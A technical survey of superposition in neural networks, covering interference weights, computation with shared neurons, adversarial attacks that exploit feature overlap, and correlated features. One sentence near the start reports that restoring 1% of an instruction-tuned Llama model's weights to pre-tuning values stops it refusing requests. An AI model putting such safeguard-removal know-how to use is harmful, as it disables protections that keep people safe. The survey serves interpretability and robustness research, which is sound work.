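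A related measure, TWERA, increases the virtual weights between features that are often active together. *Circuit Insights* (2025) notes that the results can differ greatly from the original weights and depend on the dataset. A connection that matters only on rare inputs could easily get too little weight. To learn which virtual weights to keep, Olah and colleagues suggest training a mask on them with a small penalty. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) train a mask that ranks a network's components by how much they help with a chosen task. In an instruction-tuned version of the language model Llama 3.1 8B, they found that restoring a selected 1% of the weights to their values before that tuning was enough to stop the model refusing requests. Those are actual weights, however, and virtual weights are far more numerous.

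Olah and colleagues show that an actual weight isn't always a sum of contributions from different circuits, which makes the circuits' weights harder to separate. Suppose two circuits each have to double a feature, and the features share one line as an antipodal pair, so $h = f_1 - f_2$. A single weight of 2 doubles both features, and a ReLU on each side reads out $2f_1$ or $2f_2$. Both circuits use the whole weight, so adding separate contributions of 2 would wrongly give 4. Methods from compressed sensing may therefore not apply, since they assume that compression is linear.

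Interference weights matter less when researchers explain a single output. An attribution graph traces which active features contributed to one response, so it leaves out connections from inactive features. Anthropic developed these graphs largely to avoid interference weights. The weights become a problem again when researchers want to know what a circuit does on all inputs, for instance to check that it never causes harmful behaviour. Olah and colleagues think such an analysis can quite likely ignore interference weights, but they say the claim needs serious scrutiny and describe all their results as preliminary. The weights do affect the model's outputs, so a complete account of its behaviour would have to include them.

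### Computing with shared neurons

The absolute-value network of Elhage and colleagues handles interference within a computation by making it one-sided. In the shared neuron described earlier, a first feature of size 1 sends a false signal of 4 to the second output, where an inhibiting neuron cancels it. A second feature of size 1 sends a false signal of only 1/4 to the first output.

The squared error is therefore 0 in one case and 1/16 in the other. With input weights 1 and −1 and output weights of 1, the error would be 1 in both cases, and cancelling both false signals would take two inhibiting neurons. Unequal weights make one of the false signals small, so the network only has to cancel the other.

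Many neurons in this network had one large weight and several smaller ones, so nearly all of each neuron's strongest activations came from a single feature. Researchers who look only at those activations would conclude that the neuron has one meaning. For example, in a search of ten billion tokens, 16 of the 20 strongest activations of the "prime factors" neuron in Pythia were on German words beginning with "Schönhe".

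Recognising "social security" requires a logical AND, since both words must be present. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how one layer can compute the AND of every pair of d features without a neuron for each pair. Each neuron receives a random subset of the features with weight 1 and has a bias of −1, so it fires only if at least two features in its subset are active. The readout for a particular pair averages all neurons that receive both features. Other active features also make some of these neurons fire, but averaging keeps this interference small. For a fixed number of active features, the required width grows only as a power of log d. The saving is modest at realistic sizes, though. Shi and colleagues point out that the main factor in the bound, (log d)⁸, is about 25 billion for a million features. That is only 20 times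 smaller than the number of pairs.

Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights already makes every AND readable. A probe that combines a whole layer may therefore find a feature that training didn't create and later layers don't use. The three neurons for "social security" are harder to explain as chance, but a successful readout still doesn't show that the model relies on them.

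The limit on how many features a layer can compute is separate from the limit on how many it can store. Adler and Shavit (2024) show in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that a layer with m neurons can compute at most about m²/log m features in tasks such as putting d features into any requested order. There are d! orders, so the weights must contain at least log₂(d!) bits, or roughly d log₂ d, to specify one. With m² weights and a fixed number of bits per weight, m must be at least of order $\sqrt{d \log d}$. This limit applies to networks whose weights can be set for any task in the family. Computing the AND of every pair of features is one fixed task, so a network can do it with a smaller width without contradicting the limit.

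In a network with many layers, interference can accumulate. A reading of 0.1 that should be 0 enters the next layer as a weak signal, and new interference adds to it. Hänni and colleagues insert correction layers that round each reading towards 0 or 1 and then write the features back into superposition. A network of width m can then imitate a circuit of width about $m^{3/2}$ over many layers, on all but a negligible fraction of inputs. Shi and colleagues describe the argument as a proof sketch. Adler and Shavit's construction avoids passing on errors by recovering every new feature exactly before writing it back. It sends features that affect few outputs through separate overlapping channels, a pattern that later work also found in small trained networks. Both constructions rely on features that are either 0 or 1, and rounding would destroy a feature whose exact value mattered.

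### The dispute over compressed computation

It is less clear when training finds such solutions by itself. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features. Its loss was lower than if it had computed 50 perfectly and ignored the others, which suggested that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) traced this advantage to a connection that bypassed the neurons. Combined with a random embedding of the inputs, this connection had the same effect as mixing a little of each feature into the targets for the others. The advantage disappeared without the mixing, even in a network first trained with it. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and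 Heimersheim, 2026) then trained a network without the mixing, using a loss based on the fourth power of the errors instead of the square. This network computed all 100 functions about equally well, and its loss was about 26 times lower than that of the best alternative without shared neurons.

The loss function matters here because the output is a linear function of the neurons. With 50 neurons, the outputs can vary in only 50 of the 100 dimensions, while the targets vary equally in all of them. So under squared error, no network of this form can do much better than dropping half the features, and at p = 0.02, the value in these experiments, the improvement is less than 1%. This limit doesn't apply to the absolute-value network because it has a ReLU after its output weights. The fourth power favours many small errors over a few large ones. One error of 1 has the same total square as ten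 errors of 0.32, but ten times their total fourth power.

In the resulting network, each feature activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron serves ten to twelve features. Two features share about half a neuron on average. To test whether these sets identify the features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one feature's activations onto another feature's neurons. For every pair with sets of equal size, the strongest output was then the second feature's. They also built networks with artificial sets. Balanced sets with no limit on overlap gave a loss 1.67 times that of the trained network, and rearranging them to reduce overlap lowered this to 1.12 times. Low overlap was therefore more important than the exact choice of sets. Some interference remained, and the trained network limited its effect by making all outputs somewhat too small.

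### Suppressing interference in small vision models

In *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models*, Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues (2025) studied image classifiers small enough for devices with little computing power. Since they didn't know the networks' features, they tried to suppress interference by adding an activation function called SoLU, and measured how much accuracy fell. SoLU multiplies each activation by its softmax value. Activations of 3 and 1 become 2.64 and 0.12, so weak signals, which may come from interference, almost disappear.

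The effect depended strongly on the architecture. Accuracy fell by nearly 50% in networks built from the blocks of MobileNetV2 and MobileNetV3, which expand the number of channels before applying spatial filters. It fell by about 1% in a ConvNeXt design, which applies these filters before expanding the channels. Part of the difference came from how the networks rescale their activations. The drop was 17% when the MobileNet blocks used ConvNeXt's rescaling method and 6% when ConvNeXt used theirs.

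Hollard and colleagues conclude that the MobileNet designs depend on interference and that very small networks do better without it. The accuracy drops alone don't establish this, because SoLU also weakens useful small signals and may make training harder. The measurements of overlap don't establish it either, because they compare the activations of whole channels. Two channels can be active in the same places because their features occur together, even if the feature directions are perpendicular. In MobileNetV3, the channels were mostly close to perpendicular before the switch to SoLU and more aligned after it. Hollard and colleagues attribute this to SoLU's strong response when features occur together, but one would expect the opposite if SoLU simply removed interference. Gurnee and colleagues had already suspected that attempts to remove superposition in this way either hide it or make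 models less competitive.

### Overlap between autoencoder directions

As with token directions, a low average overlap between the directions in a sparse autoencoder is almost no evidence that the network has spread its features apart. A sparse autoencoder provides a long list of latents, each with a direction and a value for each input, and the overlaps between their directions are easy to calculate. But the researcher chooses the number of latents, and if there are more latents than dimensions, some must overlap whatever the network does. With 65,536 latents in 4,096 dimensions, the typical overlap is at least 0.015, just below the 0.016 that random directions would give.

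The autoencoder's training also affects which directions it finds. Suppose two features often occur together, and a network represents them along perpendicular directions. An autoencoder trained to keep few latents active may use a single latent for both, with a direction halfway between theirs. This latent has an overlap of 0.71 with each feature, even though the features don't interfere. An autoencoder can also split one feature into several latents for different contexts. If the directions of these latents are nearly parallel, their overlaps can be mistaken for severe interference between different features.

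An autoencoder can score well on standard tests and still have these problems. Shi and colleagues cite work by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations. The problems also affect estimates computed from the latents, such as entropy-based counts of how many features a layer represents.

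The overlaps show what happens when someone reads or edits the activations along the latent directions. If two latents have an overlap of 0.3, adding 1 along the first direction raises a linear reading of the second by 0.3, whether or not either corresponds to a feature of the network. To learn about the network's own features, researchers could check whether the same overlap appears in autoencoders with different sizes, random starts and sparsity settings, and whether changing one feature disturbs the network's later use of the other. They could also use networks with known features to measure how far an autoencoder's overlaps differ from the true ones, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to use theirs to test interpretability methods.

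## Adversarial attacks that exploit overlap

Interference stays small in a trained network partly because ordinary inputs rarely activate many overlapping features whose effects all point the same way. An attacker can choose inputs that do. Some researchers think this is one reason, and perhaps the main one, that slightly altered inputs, called adversarial examples, can fool networks.

### How small overlaps add up

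Suppose a feature's overlap with each of 10,000 others is either 0.02 or −0.02, the typical size for random directions in 2,500 dimensions. On an ordinary input, ten of the others are active, each with value 1. Their combined interference is at most 0.2, reached when all ten overlaps are positive, so a bias of −0.2 followed by a ReLU removes every false reading.

As a list of feature values, this input has length √10, or about 3.16. Suppose the attacker adds a change a tenth as long, 0.316, spread equally over the 10,000 other features, so that each changes by only 0.00316. If the attacker raises the features that overlap positively with the target and lowers those that overlap negatively, each change increases the target's reading, by 10,000 × 0.00316 × 0.02 = 0.63 in total. The table compares this with other changes of the same length, assuming that the ten active features' own interference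 cancels out.

| Change of length 0.316 | Shift in the target's reading | Reading after bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| All other features, random signs | about 0.006 either way | 0 |
| Only the target feature | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| All other features, chosen signs | 0.63 | 0.43 |

Random noise is harmless here because its effects mostly cancel. The attacker's chosen change is a hundred times as effective as the noise, and it works better than increasing the target feature directly.

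In general, a change δ shifts the reading of feature i, before the bias, by the sum of $\delta_j \langle w_i, w_j \rangle$ over all features j. For a fixed length ε, the shift is largest when each $\delta_j$ is proportional to the overlap. If the directions have length 1, the largest shift is

$$\varepsilon \sqrt{\sum_j \langle w_i, w_j \rangle^2} \;=\; \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{D_i}} ,$$

where $D_i$ is the feature's dimensionality. The sum includes feature i itself, so the shift is just ε if the feature has a dimension to itself. In the example the sum is 5, and the best attack, which also raises the target a little, shifts the reading by 0.71.

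Making each overlap smaller therefore doesn't reduce the largest shift if the squares still add up to the same total. A feature in an antipodal pair and a feature with overlaps of ±0.13 with 59 others both have D = 1/2 and a largest shift of 1.41ε.

An attacker on a real network controls pixels or words, not features, so they may be unable to alter thousands of features independently. But real networks have many layers, and Gorton and Lewis (2025) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that false activations in one layer become inputs to the next, where the attacker can exploit overlaps again.

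### The 2022 test

Elhage and colleagues attacked their toy model with perturbations limited to 10% of the average input length. They first searched for attacks by gradient descent, but this often failed on very sparse inputs because most of the ReLUs output zero and the gradient then gives no direction to follow. So they calculated the best attack on each feature from its row of the Gram matrix and used the one that did the most harm.

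Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. This is expected from the formula, since the square of the largest shift is $\varepsilon^2/D_i$. More training data wouldn't remove the vulnerability, because superposition is the best solution for sparse features even with unlimited data.

They also briefly tried to reduce superposition through adversarial training, in which the network trains on attacked inputs. Superposition fell, but eliminating it completely took large attacks, with a norm 80% of the input's. Stronger attacks might have worked better, but they didn't pursue this because of the extra computation. They were also hesitant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, since there are good explanations that don't involve it.

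### A classifier with too few dimensions

The toy model reconstructs its input, while most work on adversarial examples concerns classification. In a paper first posted in October 2025, Stevinson and colleagues designed a classification task for which they could recompute the correct answer after any change to the input. Each of K classes has its own group of input values, most of them zero, and the correct class is the one whose group has the largest sum. One linear map compresses the input into m dimensions, and another produces the K scores. An attack succeeds only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct one.

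Let $W_e$ be the first map and $w_c$ the vector that reads out class c. A change δ raises the score of a wrong class t relative to the correct class s by

$$\langle W_e \delta, \, w_t - w_s \rangle = \langle \delta, \, W_e^\top (w_t - w_s) \rangle .$$

For a fixed length this is largest when δ is proportional to $W_e^\top (w_t - w_s)$. In the trained networks, the inputs for a class write along roughly the same direction that reads it out. The best attack therefore changes the inputs for each class i in proportion to

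$$\langle w_i, w_t \rangle - \langle w_i, w_s \rangle .$$

The attack can also affect classes that are not involved in the mistake. If $w_s$ and $w_t$ are perpendicular vectors in a plane, a third class vector halfway between them overlaps equally with both, so the attack does not change its inputs. If the third vector instead lies halfway between $w_s$ and $-w_t$, the attack lowers its inputs 1.4 times as much as those of class s. The networks in these two cases have the same number of dimensions and differ only in how they arrange their classes.

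The researchers compared the attacks given by this formula with those found by projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method. PGD repeatedly takes a small step to increase the loss and pulls the change back whenever it exceeds the permitted size. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten, and 0.92 for 90 classes in thirty, while it was 0 for random directions. A version with a ReLU and bias after the output gave the same results for the two larger sizes.

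The close match is partly expected, because PGD follows the gradient, which in a linear network is built from the same differences between class vectors. The formula would also hold if no classes overlapped, in which case the best attack would raise the inputs for class t and lower those for class s. Showing that overlap makes the network vulnerable requires comparing networks with and without it.

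With as many dimensions as classes, the network learned perpendicular class vectors, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded at any of the sizes tested. Any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct one. In a further test, the researchers kept the width fixed and added classes:

| Accuracy under attack | One class per dimension | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
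| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Adding classes also gives an attacker more wrong answers to aim for, so this table alone doesn't isolate the effect of overlap. In an experiment that comes closer, the researchers forced one class vector to stay perpendicular to the rest, and attacks between the other classes no longer changed that class's inputs.

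### Why attacks transfer

Superposition could explain why an attack designed for one network often fools another that was trained separately. The best attack depends only on the inner products between feature directions, which stay the same when all the directions are rotated together. Two networks with the same arrangement of features, up to rotation, therefore have the same best attacks.

Stevinson and colleagues varied how similar the networks' feature arrangements were by changing the correlations in the training data, which limit the arrangements that work well. They trained networks from different random starts and tested whether attacks on one network worked on another, using 45 pairs in each condition. When inputs were independent, the arrangements differed widely and 5% of attacks transferred. When classes occurred in correlated pairs, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring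 in which neighbours tended to be active together, nearly all the networks learned the same arrangement and 98% of attacks transferred.

The networks in each condition had learned the same task, so a shared task isn't enough for attacks to transfer. The arrangement of features clearly matters in this setting, but image classifiers trained on similar data can share much more than the overlaps between their classes.

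### The same test on image classifiers

To test whether the pattern holds in deeper networks, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which apply the transformer architecture to small patches of an image, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. For every successful attack, they used gradients to estimate how the pixel changes affected each class score. They also used the formula to calculate the difference in overlap for each class from the output weights alone. They then correlated the two sets of values across classes, leaving out the correct class and the wrong class that the attack produced, because those would match by design.

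The results below are for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The attacks change each colour value of a pixel by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 5 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average absolute overlap between classes | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Correlation between the two lists | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 57.6% | 78.2% | 87.5% | 89.1% |
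| Accuracy under attack | 11.5% | 12.9% | 13.4% | 13.8% |

With two dimensions, the output weights predict an attack's side effects well. One attack that made the model classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship". On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the correlation fell from 0.61 at a width of 20 to 0.34 at a width of 100. Two other architectures showed the same trend, including one that kept at least 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at every width.

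Part of the trend follows from the narrow layer itself, because at m = 2 two numbers determine all ten scores. A successful attack has to move the activations towards the wrong class and away from the correct one. That leaves only one other direction for them to move in, so the side effects almost have to match the overlaps.

The last row of the table matters more for the question of cause. Average overlap falls by a factor of five from left to right, but accuracy under attack barely changes. Of the images that the network classifies correctly before the attack, it still classifies about 20% correctly afterward at m = 2 and 15% at m = 10. The researchers use these figures to argue that vulnerability isn't simply due to a lack of capacity, because accuracy on blurred or noisy images rose with width, from 50% to 77%. But nearly removing overlap from the output layer did nothing to protect the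 network. Features may still overlap in earlier layers, which the experiment didn't measure, or the attacks may mainly exploit something else.

Networks without a narrow layer can develop the same pattern. With stronger weight decay, 6 dimensions instead of 29 were enough to account for 95% of the activations' variance, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability, and that it may be secondary in networks with spare capacity.

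### The case for superposition as the main cause

Gorton and Lewis, of the interpretability company Goodfire, go further and suggest that superposition may be the primary explanation, arguing that it could account for many facts about adversarial examples. On this account, adversarial changes look like noise because they alter many unrelated features, and adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs because the network loses capacity. Adversarial training also makes neurons easier to interpret, as one would expect if fewer features shared them.

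Their first experiment repeats the 2022 test with 100 features in 20 dimensions and 30 values of p between 1 and 0.1. The 2022 attack is designed to do the most damage to one output and may be far from the worst for the total squared error, so they used a different one. It adds a little noise to avoid zero gradients, then takes one step along the gradient. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a marked dip when the features formed antipodal pairs. With the 2022 attack, the correlation between vulnerability and features per dimension was about 0.99.

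They leave the dip unexplained. The formula for the largest shift doesn't predict it, since D is lower for an antipodal pair than for a triangle. But the formula ignores the ReLU, which lets only one feature of an antipodal pair have a positive reading at a time. This may limit the total error an attack can cause.

Changing p alters the inputs as well as the amount of superposition, so the second experiment kept p fixed and changed the training. Half the loss came from ordinary inputs and half from attacked ones. At a given p, adversarial training left the networks with fewer features per dimension and made them harder to attack. In the example examined in detail, the average interference was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one. Robust networks were often harder to attack than expected from their level of superposition, so the pattern of overlaps probably matters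 too.

Gorton and Lewis also looked for evidence in a real network, the image classifier ResNet18, using versions that other researchers had trained against attacks of different strengths. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations, with the number of active latents fixed at 8, 16 or 32. The more robust the network, the more accurately the autoencoders reconstructed its activations. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they can't think of another change that would produce it.

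One possible explanation is that adversarial training makes the activations vary in fewer dimensions. A fixed number of latents could then reconstruct them better, even if the number of features per dimension stayed the same.

They also found that attacked images activate more latents than ordinary ones. In the last stage of the network, the average number of active latents rose from 126 to 351 under PGD, but only to 128 under a one-step attack. This fits the idea that attacks work by slightly activating many features. However, the autoencoders were trained on ordinary images and may use extra latents for any unfamiliar input.

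### A feature count that sometimes rises

If superposition causes vulnerability, networks that become robust should have less of it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this with a count of features that doesn't require knowing what they are. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer, add up the activations of each latent over many inputs, and divide by the total to get its share $q_i$. The number of effective features is

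$$F = e^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_i q_i \ln q_i ,$$

where H is the Shannon entropy of the shares. Four latents with equal shares give F = 4. If one has 97% of the total and the others 1% each, F is only 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives their measure of superposition, which they consider present when the ratio exceeds 1. In toy models with known features, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the values they calculated directly from the weights.

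Adversarial training raised F, the number of effective features, in some networks and lowered it in others. Networks that distinguished two classes of image used up to twice as many effective features after it, while networks with ten classes used up to 60% fewer. Single-layer networks with 8 hidden units lost features on every task, while those with 512 gained them even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, F fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the later ones. The rise in the later layers disappeared when the network was narrowed to a quarter of its width.

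Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, while a network short of capacity drops some features. This doesn't explain their finding that, in some tasks, mild adversarial training increased F and stronger training reduced it below its starting value.

These results rule out the simple prediction that robustness always goes with fewer features. They don't show that robust networks have more interference, because F doesn't measure overlap. Suppose a layer of 100 neurons represents 20 equally active features in perpendicular directions, and adversarial training adds 40 more that are just as active, with all 60 directions perpendicular to one another. F would triple, but there would still be no interference between the features.

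| Measure | Where researchers used it | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Total squared length of the feature directions, per dimension | Gorton and Lewis, toy model | Making the same directions longer |
| Autoencoder error with a fixed number of active latents | Gorton and Lewis, ResNet18 | Activations that vary in fewer dimensions |
| Effective features per neuron | Bereska and colleagues, all networks | More even use of features, or use of spare dimensions |
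| Average absolute overlap between class vectors | Stevinson and colleagues, output layer | Nothing else, but it covers only one layer |

The findings on ResNet-18 may therefore be compatible. Gorton and Lewis used networks trained on ImageNet, a much harder task than CIFAR-10, and Bereska and colleagues would expect robust networks to drop features on harder tasks. Computing F and the reconstruction error for the same networks would show whether the two measures conflict. But both depend on sparse autoencoders, and Bereska and colleagues advise using F for comparisons rather than as a literal count.

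### Which features a robust network drops

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026), an independent researcher, studies which features adversarial training removes, using the same toy model as Gorton and Lewis with p between 0.10 and 0.22. Adversarially trained networks again represented fewer features than ordinary ones.

Elimadi then split the 100 features into two groups, multiplying the values of 30 by 6 and those of the other 70 by 0.2. At every p, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features. The ordinary network kept all 100 when p was 0.12 or less, so it could represent the weak features when it wasn't under attack.

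The size of the attack largely explains this. At p = 0.10, about three strong features are active on a typical input, each with a value near 5.7, so the input has a length of roughly 9.5. A 10% attack is about 0.95 long, five times the value of an active weak feature, so the attacker can create or erase any weak feature, even one with its own dimension. A network trained on attacked inputs therefore gains little from keeping the weak features, regardless of how much they overlap.

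The result complicates the argument from adversarial training. Robust networks may have less superposition because they have dropped features that were easy to attack even without superposition. In that case, superposition would fall as a side effect, and superposition needn't have caused the vulnerability.

### Predictive but fragile features

Elimadi takes the idea of such features from an influential rival account. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed that images contain many patterns that people don't notice, which help predict the correct label but which a small change can destroy. A network trained only for accuracy tends to use these patterns because they improve its predictions, and an attacker can then fool it by altering them. On this account the weakness comes from the data, and it would exist even if every feature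 had its own dimension.

The best-known evidence in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" comes from mislabelled images. The researchers made small alterations to images so that a network took them for a wrong class, gave each image that wrong label, and trained a new network on the result. The new network then classified ordinary images correctly. To a human, the training labels were wrong, so the network must have learned from the alterations, which must have contained patterns that help to identify the class.

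Gorton and Lewis reply that attacks consist of interfering combinations of useful circuits, so a network can learn something useful from them too. The formulas above give this some support, because the best attack on an overlapping feature also raises the feature itself. In the example with 10,000 small overlaps, the target feature accounts for a fifth of the attack's squared length. An attack that exploits interference therefore contains some real evidence for the wrong class, though it's unclear whether that would be enough to train a good classifier.

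The two accounts are compatible. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that the same feature could be robust or fragile depending on how its direction overlaps with the directions that matter for the decision. Researchers would have to vary one mechanism while holding the other fixed to find out how much each contributes.

Elimadi's experiment would be easy to adapt for this purpose. With 100 dimensions instead of 20, the weak features would no longer have to overlap with anything. If adversarial training still removed them, their fragility alone would be enough to explain the removal. Keeping the original 20 dimensions but making the attack much shorter than a weak feature would instead test the effect of interference.

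One possible test of whether attacks exploit overlap is to see if attacks made for one image classifier also transfer to another. Stevinson and colleagues also took a vision transformer trained on millions of other images, adapted it to CIFAR-10, and added the narrow layer. The class vectors were about equally spaced, but their order varied at random between training runs. Attacks should therefore transfer poorly between these runs if they depend on the overlaps in that layer, but well if they alter fragile patterns that all the networks have learned from the same images.

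The most direct test would be to reduce overlap throughout a real network without changing which features it uses, and then attack it. Gorton and Lewis say they have no way to control superposition in real networks, so their evidence from ResNet18 covers only the effect of robustness on superposition, not the reverse.

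## Correlated features and overlap that helps

Attacks rely on unusual combinations of features, but in ordinary inputs some features tend to occur together. For example, a text that mentions December is more likely than most to mention Christmas. Most of the theory so far leaves out such correlations because it assumes that features are independent. Training sometimes keeps the directions of correlated features especially far apart, which limits interference between features that would otherwise interfere often. But it can also place them close together, so that each feature improves the reading of the other.

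### Features that switch on together

Elhage and colleagues tested this in 2022 by giving their toy model features that came in sets. In a correlated set, one random draw made the features either all zero or all active, and each active feature got its own random value between 0 and 1. Fur, ears and eyes might form such a set in an image classifier. In an anticorrelated set, either every feature was zero or exactly one, picked at random, was active.

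*Toy Models of Superposition* describes experiments on many small networks, mostly with two dimensions so that the directions could be seen. If there is room, the network gives correlated features perpendicular directions. If there isn't, it places them as close together as possible, with positive overlap rather than negative where it can. With even less room, it merges them into a single direction that stores their sum. Anticorrelated features tend to get opposite directions, which adds no error if the two are never active together.

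The preference for perpendicular directions was strong. A larger network with two sets of correlated features was in superposition overall, but the features within each set were nearly perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues suggest that if real networks do the same, researchers could treat the features active on one kind of input as if they were not in superposition, and analyse them with principal component analysis (PCA).

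One possible test for polysemantic neurons, those with mixed meanings, is to compare two separately trained networks. The test would work if each network grouped features on neurons at random. But these results show that correlations strongly influence the grouping, so both networks may well mix the same features.

### Three pairs in a plane

In another experiment, the network had two dimensions for six features in three correlated pairs. When the features were very sparse, they formed a regular hexagon with the two partners of each pair side by side. A short calculation shows why this is a good arrangement. Let all directions have length 1, and let both features of one pair have the value 1:

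| Angle between partners | Reading of each partner | Readings of the other four after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 1.5 | all 0 |
| 120° | 0.5 | 1 for the feature between them, 0 for the rest |
| 180° | 0 | all 0 |

When the partners are side by side, each one adds 0.5 to the reading of its other neighbour, and its partner adds −0.5 to the same reading, so the two errors cancel. The partners' own readings are 50% too high, which the network can correct by shortening all the directions to a squared length of 2/3. The readings are then exact when the two partners' values are equal. When the values differ, one neighbour still has a false reading of a third of the difference.

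As the features became less sparse, the partners gradually merged, and in the densest runs the solution was equivalent to PCA. When a pair has to share a single dimension, merging gives a lower expected loss than opposite directions at any sparsity (p/12 compared with p/3). Merging is also never worse than dropping one feature and reporting its average. The network loses the difference between the partners, but at p = 0.05 their sum accounts for 87% of the pair's variance.

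Elhage and colleagues conclude that PCA and superposition are complementary strategies, with PCA working better as features become more correlated and superposition as they become sparser.

### When overlap supplies part of the answer

Prieto and colleagues argue that this trade-off leaves out a property of real data, which often vary mainly along a few directions. A network can use this to make interference add to the correct reading. In the 2022 sets, partner features switch on together but their values are independent, so their sum never determines their difference.

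Two features that are always 0 or 1 show when this pays. Let each be active with probability p, and let c be the probability that the second is active when the first is. They share one dimension. If they point the same way, each with a squared length of 1/2, both readings are $(f_1 + f_2)/2$. This is exact when both features are active or neither is, and each reading is off by 1/2 when only one is active, so the expected total error is p(1 − c). Opposite directions fail only when both features are active, at a cost of 2pc. For p = 0.05:

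| c | Same direction | Opposite directions | One dropped, average reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (independent) | 0.0475 | 0.005 | 0.0475 |
| 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.0475 |
| 0.33 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.0475 |
| 0.80 | 0.010 | 0.080 | 0.0475 |

Opposite directions are best for independent features and the same direction is best for strongly correlated ones, with the switch at c = 1/3. In the last row, when both features are active, each reading gets 0.5 from its own feature and 0.5 from the other, so removing the interference would halve a correct reading. However, when features share a direction and only one is active, no decoder can determine which one it is.

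With more dimensions, features can help each other and still remain distinct. Measure each value from its average. The best linear network then reads feature i as

$$\hat f_i = P_{ii} f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} P_{ij} f_j ,$$

where $P = W^\top W$ projects onto the m directions in which the data vary most. If the data vary only in those m directions, the projection changes nothing and every reading is exact. The interference in the reading of feature i is then exactly $(1 - P_{ii}) f_i$, the part that the feature's own term leaves out. Suppose twelve features lie evenly around a circle in two dimensions and their values vary only in that plane. Each direction then has a squared length of 1/6, so a feature supplies a sixth of its own reading and the other eleven supply the rest.

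Prieto and colleagues use "linear superposition" for features that overlap but that a linear readout can still recover to within a chosen tolerance. In non-linear superposition, only a non-linear decoder can recover the features that accurately, as when two independent features lie on one line. Earlier results showing that a linear readout gains nothing from superposition assumed uncorrelated features.

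Linear superposition also needs smaller weights. A network that relies on the ReLU to filter interference needs a vector of length about 1 for each feature it represents, so the squared lengths for d features add up to about d. In linear superposition, which projects the features onto m dimensions, the squared lengths add up to m, which is 2 instead of 12 in the circle example. Weight decay and a narrow layer should therefore both favour linear superposition.

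A synthetic test with twelve cyclically correlated features partly supports this. The linear network arranged the features in a circle whenever it had fewer than twelve dimensions. The network with a ReLU did so only below six dimensions, and from six to ten it used antipodal pairs instead. Twelve features need at least six dimensions to fit as antipodal pairs, so the ReLU network seems to have switched to pairs as soon as they fit. With twelve dimensions, each feature had its own dimension.

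### Ten thousand words from Wikipedia

Prieto and colleagues trained the 2022 toy model on word lists so that the features would be naturally correlated but still all known. The features were the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding very common words such as prepositions. Each feature was 1 if its word appeared anywhere in a passage of 20 lines or paragraphs, and 0 otherwise. The training set contained about 1.6 million passages.

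With 200 dimensions, the directions of related words formed clusters, such as verbs, names and sports. Within the science cluster, medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology had their own regions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but reappeared when the researchers added weight decay.

In the articles, January occurs more often with December and February than with August, and PCA on the month columns of the data gives a circle even without a network. The month directions in a trained network with 1,000 dimensions also formed a circle, and the directions for seasonal words such as "Christmas" and "summer" pointed towards those of their months. The clusters and cycles also appeared with a second text collection and in a small transformer whose task was to list the words in its input so far.

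A linear decoder explained 98% of the months' variance, and no two months were perpendicular, so the months meet the definition of linear superposition. But the definition only requires some overlap, so this doesn't show how much other words contribute to a month's reading. In a network with 800 dimensions, using a threshold of 0.5 for the explained variance, the researchers found 522 words in linear superposition, the most frequent ones, and 4,073 in non-linear superposition. The same caution applies to this count, because the 522 words are fewer than the dimensions and some of them may have had a direction nearly to themselves.

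A better test compares a word's reading on its own with its reading in a real passage. If interference is only noise, the reading should be most accurate when the word is alone. "Christmas" alone gave a reading of about 0.2 instead of 1, and in 81% of the passages that contained it, the other words brought the reading closer to 1. "December" was one of the words that helped. When every month is present, the months' contributions nearly cancel, so a table of monthly rainfall doesn't produce a false "Christmas". "Beatles" depended on context even more. Alone it was hardly readable, but over real passages the network explained more than half of its variance, with help from related words. When a passage contained related words but didn't mention the band, the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed the false reading.

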